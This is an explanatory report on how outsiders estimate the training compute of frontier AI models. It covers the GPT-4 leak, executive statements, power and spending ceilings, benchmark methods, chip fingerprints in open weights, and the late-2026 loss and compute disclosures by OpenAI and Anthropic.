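The best-known estimate is for GPT-4. In July 2023, four months after OpenAI's report, Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, gave SemiAnalysis subscribers details of the model that they had gathered "from many sources", which they didn't name. According to The Decoder (2023), the paid article soon leaked on Twitter and Pastebin. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a repost of the leaked details, gives about 25,000 A100s, 90 to 100 days and an MFU of 32–36%. Taking the middle of each range, the hardware method gives:

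25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The ends of the ranges give 1.9 and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The leaked text also states a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this probably doesn't confirm the estimate, because whoever wrote the figures down seems to have calculated the MFU from that total. Dividing the total by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed gives 35% for 90 days and 32% for 100 days, almost exactly the stated MFU range.

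A year later, in the same publication, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) repeated the total and the duration but put the cluster at about 20,000 A100s. With that many chips, the MFU would have to be 40–44%.

The total may have come from the architecture method instead. The Decoder lists 13 trillion training tokens and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process each token. The experts alone account for 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching 2.15 × 10²⁵ requires another 54 billion active parameters in the parts of the model that every token uses, which is possible given the rounded total of 1.8 trillion parameters. The leaked figures are therefore consistent with each other, but they all have the same origin, and an error in the token count would cause a proportional error in the compute total.

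Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on reported hardware and training duration. Its methodology notes cite this estimate as an example of the "speculative" category, since it relies on secondhand reporting. Taken literally, that rating allows anything from about twice GPT-3's compute to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The category is clearly too coarse for this case, and Epoch's list of large models rates the same estimate "low-precision", one step better than "speculative".

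Another developer, Inflection, provided weak outside evidence when it said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% as much training compute as GPT-4. It had reported 10²⁵ FLOP for the earlier Inflection-2. If Inflection-2.5 used at least that much, GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch AI's figure. But Inflection didn't say how it knew GPT-4's total, and it may have relied on the same leak.

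The estimate of GPT-4's training compute has since been used as a unit of measurement. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 such runs a month. If GPT-4 took half as much compute as estimated, the site could complete 46. Readers of such comparisons probably don't realize that they depend on a 2023 leak.

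### Statements by suppliers and executives: GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI said it had built GPT-6 Astra with its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted on X that the chips were Grace Blackwells (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026).

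Huang's statement identifies the chip, which OpenAI's didn't name. But his number, as quoted, is ambiguous, because "~100K+" means both "about" and "more than", and because Nvidia's GB200 combines one Grace processor with two Blackwell GPUs. A hundred thousand GB200s would contain 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI's wording suggests that Huang was counting GPUs.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* has the right number in its headline, but its text mistakenly describes the GPUs as server racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, that would mean 7.2 million GPUs for Astra.

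Neither statement gives the length of the run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s, based on peak speed with 8-bit numbers. That works out to about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. At 40% MFU and 16-bit precision, 100,000 GPUs perform 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so a 90-day run comes to three times as much as a 30-day run:

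| Assumption | 30 days (FLOP) | 90 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, 40% MFU | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit numbers, 35% MFU | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 16-bit numbers, 14% (Beam's average MFU times its goodput) | 9 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

The second row uses the highest 8-bit MFU that Patel and Nishball reported for large runs on H100s. The highest of the six results is 15 times the lowest, and all six assume that exactly 100,000 GPUs were in use throughout. If OpenAI's "more than 100,000" was a peak, or included GPUs that only produced attempts for reinforcement learning, even the lowest result could be too high for the updates alone. If it meant 150,000, every result would rise by half.

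Statements like these tend to give the most newsworthy number. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling this "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". The quote gives a round number that no earlier run had reached, but omits the number of days, which isn't news. Nvidia has made vaguer claims. In *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA*, a post about GPT-5.2, Eassa wrote that OpenAI had trained and deployed the model on Nvidia systems "including" Hopper and GB200 chips. That statement covers training and serving customers together and gives no chip count for either.

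Executives' public statements can make a model's training compute fairly easy to estimate, even when the company is otherwise secretive. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and rates the estimate "high-precision", partly because of statements from xAI and Elon Musk. Grok 3 received one of nine compute points in the Transparency Index.

### Ceilings from power and spending

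A developer's total computing capacity sets an upper limit on its training compute. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into chip counts by dividing them by the power each chip needs, including its server and other computing equipment. That is about 1,450 watts for an H100 and 2,090 for a GB200.

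The result depends on the mix of chips, since 1.9 gigawatts could have powered 1.3 million H100s or 900,000 GB200s, which would have done the work of 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match what Nvidia was selling shortly before. It also allows for rounding in OpenAI's figures and for a 10% chance that they include cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for chips. Its central estimate is equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

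A separate calculation divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending, $16.3 billion, by the price of renting GPUs, which gives 1.64 million GPUs. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending, partly because the rate of spending on December 31 has to be estimated from an annual total.

The data on Anthropic are worse. The main source for its capacity is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which puts it at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. As a rival, OpenAI may have reasons to overstate or understate the number, so Epoch AI uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo implies that it had about 75% as much power. Perhaps Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or pays less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI pays for Nvidia's, or the two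 figures count different things. The memo's figure implies the equivalent of 1.1 to 1.3 million H100s, depending on how many of the chips are Amazon's Trainium2. One Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, so a total above a million is at least plausible.

For the other large developers, it is hard to know how much computing capacity to attribute to each one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's chips, with the rest going to cloud customers and other products. Developers may also rent out data centers they own. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 site, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic.

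Ceilings are good for catching gross mistakes. PC Gamer's figure of 100,000 racks would have required about 15 gigawatts, eight times OpenAI's whole capacity at the end of 2025. Ceilings are much less useful for estimating the compute of an actual run, because much of a fleet serves customers and much of the rest runs experiments. At 40% MFU, OpenAI's full end-of-2025 fleet could have performed 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about seven times the 90-day figure for Astra in the first row of the table.

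A model's final training run can account for a small share of a developer's spending on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive model of that period. Based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, Epoch estimates that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. It also estimates that the run lasted 90 to 165 days and that each GPU-hour cost $1.50 to $3. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, or 8% of the budget. At the top of all three ranges, the run would have cost $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the budget.

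Older evidence would have led to a very different guess. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), drawing on GPT-3, OPT and BLOOM among others, estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion by 2.2 gives $2.3 billion for final runs, which is hard to reconcile with the estimates for its models. A ratio taken from single models can't be expected to hold for a company that tests many ideas at once, some of which never lead to a release.

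The maximum compute available for a training run can rise without actual runs getting larger. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI expected its research computing costs to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion over the same period.

### Benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute generally score higher on benchmarks, so a model's scores give some indication of its compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. To estimate the compute of another model, it finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks.

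The group tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was fairly close, at 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP compared with the actual 3.8 × 10²⁵, but the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times its actual compute.

The DeepSeek error is what we would expect if the developer used efficient methods, because the calculation attributes the extra performance to extra compute. Training a model specifically to do well on popular tests would also inflate the estimate. The curves go out of date as methods improve, so Epoch AI declined to give a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it was estimating and would have appeared to use more compute than it did. The method could only be tested on models whose compute is known, and nobody can check whether it works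 equally well on the closed models it is meant for.

Reasoning models are a bigger obstacle because they improve their scores by doing more computation when answering, so the old relationship between training compute and scores may not hold. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for them. Its mid-2025 list of models over 10²⁵ FLOP includes o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but gives no estimates for them. Epoch AI included them because each was probably built on a large model by a company with plenty of chips. Most flagship models are now reasoning models, so the method applies to few of them.

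### Prices

Sometimes an executive says roughly what a model cost to train. Dividing that cost by the price of a GPU-hour gives the number of GPU-hours, which can be converted to FLOP using the hardware method. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". From this, Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

The range of estimates is wide mostly because "a few tens of millions" of dollars could reasonably describe either $20 million or $80 million. At $2 per H100-hour, 16-bit precision and 40% MFU, $20 million buys 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and $80 million buys 5.7 × 10²⁵. Uncertainty about the hourly price and number format widens the range further. Anthropic released figures in late 2026 that can be used to check estimates for Claude.

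The price customers pay per token also hints at a model's size. Running costs rise with the number of active parameters, so an expensive model is probably large. But the leaked figures for GPT-4 show that this estimate is rough even when the running cost is known. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 cost three times as much to run as a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Scaling in proportion gives 525 billion active parameters, almost twice the 276 billion implied by the leaked compute total. According to the leak, the extra cost came from larger clusters and lower utilization.

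Outsiders see the price of running a model but not the developer's cost, so they also have to guess the profit margin. Epoch AI considers a 50% margin plausible for OpenAI in 2024, which would make the price double the cost. Even if outsiders get the parameter count right, they still don't know the number of training tokens, which the price doesn't reveal.

### How the errors combine

Suppose an estimate of the chip count could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the duration by 1.5 and the MFU by 1.3. Multiplying the three gives 2.9, but that is the worst case, in which every error points the same way. If the errors are independent, some will usually cancel. The standard way to combine them is to take logarithms, which turn factors into distances, and then add the squares:

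exp √((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.3)²) ≈ 1.9

If each factor marks a 90% range, the combined factor does too, so an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP would have a 90% range of 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵. Removing the largest error would narrow this range the most. Knowing the duration exactly would reduce the combined factor from 1.9 to 1.6, while knowing the MFU exactly would reduce it only to about 1.8.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* does the same thing by simulation, drawing each input at random from a plausible range thousands of times and measuring the spread of the results. Its cost estimates for models trained on GPUs are accurate to within a factor of about three or four. Its estimates for OPT can be checked against the model's logbook, which gives a price of $2,500 per hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The paper estimated $1.5 million from rental prices and $700,000 from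 the purchase price of the hardware.

The errors are often not independent. Someone who uses the full size of a cluster and the full time between two announcements is likely to overestimate both, which pushes the combined error towards 2.9. In the GPT-4 leak, the errors probably offset each other, because a chip count that is too high leads to a calculated MFU that is too low, and their product stays the same. The product is then exactly as reliable as the compute total used to calculate the MFU.

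A second method helps only if it has different weaknesses. For GPT-4.5, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips and days, at 40% MFU, gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The group had estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ from benchmark scores, about a quarter as much. By the formula above, with the same factor of 1.3 for MFU, the hardware estimate could be off by a factor of about 1.8. The benchmark method is sometimes off by a factor of 5, so the two estimates don't strictly contradict each other. But someone who saw only one of them would have been misled about how much was known.

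### What selective disclosure does to trends

Estimates for single models feed into claims about the whole industry. Epoch AI found that the training compute of leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and split that growth into three parts:

| Cause | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

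Because the three factors multiply, each factor's share here is the logarithm of its growth divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The calculation omits utilization because too few models had an estimate for it. Among models with an estimate, utilization grew about 1.1-fold a year, which would account for roughly 7% of the total.

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.6-fold a year, compared with 4.2-fold for the direct trend. The group explains that each trend rests on a different set of models, because one developer gives a chip count and another a duration. For models where all three facts are available, the product grows 4.3-fold a year, which isn't significantly different from the direct trend. But over five years, growth rates of 3.6 and 4.2 lead to estimates that differ by about a factor of two, only because developers disclosed different facts.

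A larger problem is that developers of the largest models stopped publishing full descriptions of their clusters. A trend based only on such descriptions would run from Llama 3 405B in July 2024 to Beam in November 2026 and wrongly show frontier compute falling by a factor of 11. Including estimates avoids that error but makes the trend depend on the methods above. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, only nine have a high-precision estimate and eight have no estimate. The figure for Claude Opus 4 is based on a guess for an earlier, smaller Claude model. In May 2026 Epoch AI acknowledged that it had limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

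Selective disclosure can also bias a trend upward. Companies like to announce records, so they brief the press about a run on 100,000 GPUs but may not do so for a smaller successor. If that happens often, the public data will mostly cover the largest runs and miss cases like GPT-5, where a developer used less compute than before. Companies also announce chip counts more often than training durations, so the first row of the table is easier to keep up to date than the second.

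Run length can't keep growing at that rate. After three years of 1.53-fold annual growth, a 90-day run would grow to almost 11 months, and better chips and methods would arrive before it finished. Any forecast that extends the past split must account for what will replace the longer runs.

### Traces of the chip in a model's weights

Outsiders can now identify the type of chip used to train an open-weight model even if the developer doesn't disclose it. Will DePue described the method in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

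Before training starts, software sets a model's parameters to random numbers. A starting value called a seed determines the sequence of numbers, and the software divides the work among the chip's processor cores, so the number of cores affects which number ends up in which parameter. Training changes the parameters but doesn't erase every trace of their initial values. *SeedPrints*, a paper on a related technique, found that biases from a model's seed remain detectable in its predictions throughout training, though the technique was meant to identify the seed, not the chip.

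DePue recovered traces of the weights' initial values from the published weights and searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that reproduces them. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. The older Hopper chips leave a different pattern, but the method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200.

| Model | Fingerprint | Estimated GPUs for training |
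|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300, same seed as K3 | No separate estimate |
| MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Ling-3.1-flash (Ant Group) | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |

The six models may represent only five training runs, because K3.1-Pro shares K3's seed and could be the same model with further training.

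Chance is a very poor explanation for these results. With so many combinations, some will match by accident, but the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, and the strongest evidence for each of the six is 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also agreed with the developer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

Unemployment Labs also confirmed the match on physical Blackwell chips for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, which together cover both core counts. This check guards against a mistake in the lab's reconstruction of how the chips arrange random numbers, but it doesn't show whether other hardware could produce the same pattern. The only candidate DePue identified was specially configured AMD hardware, which he ruled out for V4-Flash and considered very unlikely for the other five models. The US also restricts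 exports of that hardware to China.

The fingerprint shows where the initial values came from. Software sets them once, before the first training step, so a developer could set them on a single Blackwell server, save the result and train the model on other hardware. There is no obvious reason to do so, since the cluster that trains a model normally initializes it too. DePue's inference that Blackwell chips did the training is therefore reasonable, but nobody can confirm it from the weights.

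A Hopper fingerprint also doesn't show that a developer had no Blackwell chips. Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, has Hopper-era weights except for a small part that matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot probably added that part later, on newer chips. If it had continued training on those chips without adding anything, the model would still have looked entirely Hopper-trained.

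The weights also don't show where the chips were or how a company got access to them. K3's fingerprint fits the type of chip in Kratsios's allegation, but it would be the same whether the servers were in China or Thailand, and whether or not anyone had broken the export rules.

DePue calculated the GPU counts in the table with the architecture method, not from the fingerprints. He assumed 35% utilization and, for most of the models, a run of two to three months. The full range for K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 GPUs. As a check, he applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs, close to the actual 2,048. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because V3's published figures also imply 35% utilization at 16-bit precision.

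The method can also check developers' disclosures. The Hugging Face audit by Ríos and colleagues linked Zhipu to Huawei's Ascend chips, but the newest Zhipu GLM model that DePue could read has an Nvidia Hopper fingerprint. Both findings can be right if Zhipu trained different models on different chips, or started training one on Nvidia's chips and continued on Huawei's. Outsiders can't use the method on closed models like GPT-6 Astra because they don't have the weights.

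## November and December 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI release figures that test the estimates

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had published almost nothing about their recent training runs, released figures that could be compared with outsiders' estimates. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on December 4. The same day, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

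Pretraining loss, which OpenAI also charted in its GPT-4 report, measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (RL). The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the figures as log-perplexity, another name for the same quantity. If the values are per token and use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave it 47%. The values below for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

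| Developer | Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 0.91 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
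| Anthropic | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two companies' loss values can't be compared directly, because each company measured loss on its own code, and repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, also affects the loss, because smaller tokens are usually easier to guess. Taken at face value, the numbers would put Claude 1 far ahead of the best model OpenAI had more than three years later. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, warns that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

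Even one company's curve needs careful interpretation. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this change, and says OpenAI admits its test set is small. A team can also shift the loss by changing how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) at the end of pretraining.

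Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for all developers. Measuring loss per character instead of per token would solve most of the problem of comparing models with different tokenizers. They are more worried that companies could game the measure. In the extreme example they give, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite loss on any text containing it.

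### What Anthropic's limit covers

Kaplan and McCandlish are listed first on the 2020 paper behind the factor of 6 in the architecture method, so they know how researchers normally count training compute. Neither explained how Anthropic had counted it here, but McCandlish did clarify that the limit includes RL and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

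Anthropic gave no total for any individual model. It didn't name the chips or say how many it used, for how long or at what utilization. Readers can't tell from an upper limit whether a model was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a tenth of that, though McCandlish said many of the models fell far below the limit.

Anthropic didn't say how it counted compute, and the method could change the total a lot. In RL, as with Beam, most of the GPUs may be producing attempts at tasks while only a few update the model. A total that includes RL could cover both groups or only the GPUs that update the model. Anthropic also didn't say whether it counts the compute that other models used to write synthetic training data.

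A model's compute count also depends on where its training is taken to begin. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same pretraining loss, as do Mythos Preview and Fable 5, which suggests that some releases share a pretrained model. A full count would include the shared pretraining for every release. Counting only the compute added since the previous release would make it much easier to stay under the limit.

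The word "most" allows exceptions, and these are most likely the largest models. Anthropic's releases in 2026 included small models such as Haiku 5.5, which count toward the majority. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly posts compute estimates on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He expects the models below the limit to include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0. The models below the limit can't all be small, because McCandlish said they include some frontier-pushing models, though he didn't name any.

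### The outside estimates

Epoch AI had earlier estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Anthropic's limit doesn't apply to that model because it came out in February 2025. But if the range is right, most 2026 Claude models took no more compute than the highest figure Epoch AI considered plausible for a much weaker model a year earlier.

The loss curve also raises a problem for that estimate, which Epoch AI derived from Anthropic's hint about the model's cost. The identical losses suggest that 3.7 Sonnet shares its pretraining with 3.5 Sonnet. If so, the cost might include the original pretraining or only the work done since. If it includes only the later work, the model's full training compute would be higher than the cost implies.

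Nesov's estimate is a better test because it covers models released in 2026. Before the disclosure, he had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 series with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the limit. His revised guess changes several assumptions:

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
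| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilization when serving customers | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Training cluster, in H100s | About 50,000 | About 25,000 |

He didn't state a new total in FLOP, but the architecture method gives one (6 × tokens per parameter × parameters²):

before: 6 × 120 × (650 × 10⁹)² ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP

after: 6 × 60 × (450 × 10⁹)² ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first result matches his original guess. The second is about a quarter of that guess, because the smaller model and the lower token ratio each roughly halve it. The estimated cluster shrinks only by half because a chip takes about twice as long to do a 16-bit operation as an 8-bit one.

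The list includes utilization when serving customers because Nesov had checked the model's size against Anthropic's prices and profit margins. A model with fewer active parameters costs less to run, so at the same price Anthropic's margin would be larger than he believed. Assuming lower utilization brings the estimated cost back up.

The revised total agrees with the limit because Nesov chose his new assumptions to fit it. He could also have reached 10²⁶ FLOP by keeping the original 120 tokens per parameter and lowering the active parameters to about 370 billion, or by keeping the original 650 billion parameters and lowering the ratio to about 39. If the Opus 4 models are among the "most", the disclosure shows that the old estimate was probably at least three times too high, but not which assumption was wrong.

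Nesov also lowered his forecast for the next generation of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced on November 30 that the company would delay its next frontier pretraining run by at least six weeks. Nesov now expects that run to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit precision. He had expected a 2027 frontier model to take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit precision.

It would have been hard to tell from spending that the runs were so small. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of the 16-bit peak, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, so one quarter's spending would pay for about 70 runs of that size. Much of the money presumably goes into serving customers, and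 Kaplan says that experiments, synthetic data and RL still need enormous amounts of compute.

The limit doesn't necessarily apply to other developers. At 40% MFU, the 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, and OpenAI hasn't indicated that it stopped training that soon. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals but acknowledges that Anthropic can't see their data.

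### OpenAI's loss since early 2026

OpenAI's curve bends sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, or seven times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. 凤凰网 reports that METR's estimates range from 4 to 10 times.

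At the old rate, the improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model would have taken about 16 months. OpenAI had both in November.

The ratio is so high partly because the earlier line is so flat. thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend is a measurement artifact, though he doubts it.

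gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as the product of two years of research. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had saved up, and then trained several larger models in quick succession on computing power it already had. The author doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

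Anthropic's curve gives this account some support. Anthropic's loss fell by an average of about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the unreleased model of November, roughly twice as fast. Comparing each company only with its own past avoids the problem of different units. If a general speed-up in research explained OpenAI's bend, Anthropic's curve should probably have bent more than it did. This is only suggestive, because the later period covers only seven months and few models.

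### Why loss doesn't reveal compute

Cotra and colleagues also discuss what additional data would help to interpret the bend. Training compute for each model would be especially useful, because loss alone can't separate larger runs from better methods. The curve that OpenAI fitted in the GPT-4 report shows why. Suppose that better methods make each FLOP m times as effective as before. The curve then becomes:

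L = a(mC)ᵇ + c

The loss depends only on the product of m and C, so tripling the compute gives the same loss as making the methods three times as effective. If OpenAI published a, b and c along with the loss, readers could calculate how much the product grew, but not how much of that growth came from buying more chips.

Better data and methods can make training much more efficient. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and changes to the models and training procedure made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, nearly doubling efficiency every year. Patel and Han scored their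 models on benchmarks because they couldn't compare losses fairly between models trained on different data. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, and each of their models used a ten-millionth as much compute as Anthropic's limit.

METR has seen non-public evidence about Anthropic. In a separate review of Anthropic's research, it concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's recent acceleration, according to a passage quoted in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). That fits McCandlish's statement. But dprkay found METR's sentence ambiguous, because it could rule out a faster growth rate without ruling out a one-time jump in compute with the first Mythos model.

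OpenAI's losses offer limited support for one earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to a smaller base model with more post-training. GPT-5.2 has a higher pretraining loss than GPT-4.5, as expected from a smaller pretraining run. The curve isn't enough to determine how much compute GPT-4.5 used. Epoch AI estimated that by two methods, and the results differed by a factor of four.

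Loss also doesn't reflect the compute used for RL. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, although OpenAI reported using ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports that the three models score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137.

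The reverse also happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss improved sharply without a matching bend in the capability indexes. Researchers at METR suggested on December 5 that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for instance when reasoning at length. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

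### Why the companies accepted the cost

Pachocki acknowledges that the loss figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he considers this less important than the urgent need for industry-wide safety measures. He wants developers to adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and not to exceed them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes Anthropic's release as a response "in kind" and says he is eager to work on shared measures. He disagrees with OpenAI about relying on loss, mainly because loss doesn't account for RL. McCandlish conceded that releasing the compute limit would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but he judged the subject too important to keep secret because people had overestimated how much compute Claude models need and were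 basing expectations and regulation on those overestimates.

Each company therefore published the number that helped its own argument. OpenAI, which had proposed limits on loss, released loss figures. Anthropic, which had argued that a run's compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, released a surprisingly low compute figure. This may explain why neither company released its other figures, though it doesn't make either number wrong.

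Anthropic had shared much less a month earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". After OpenAI's release, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and thezvi called on Anthropic to follow OpenAI's example.

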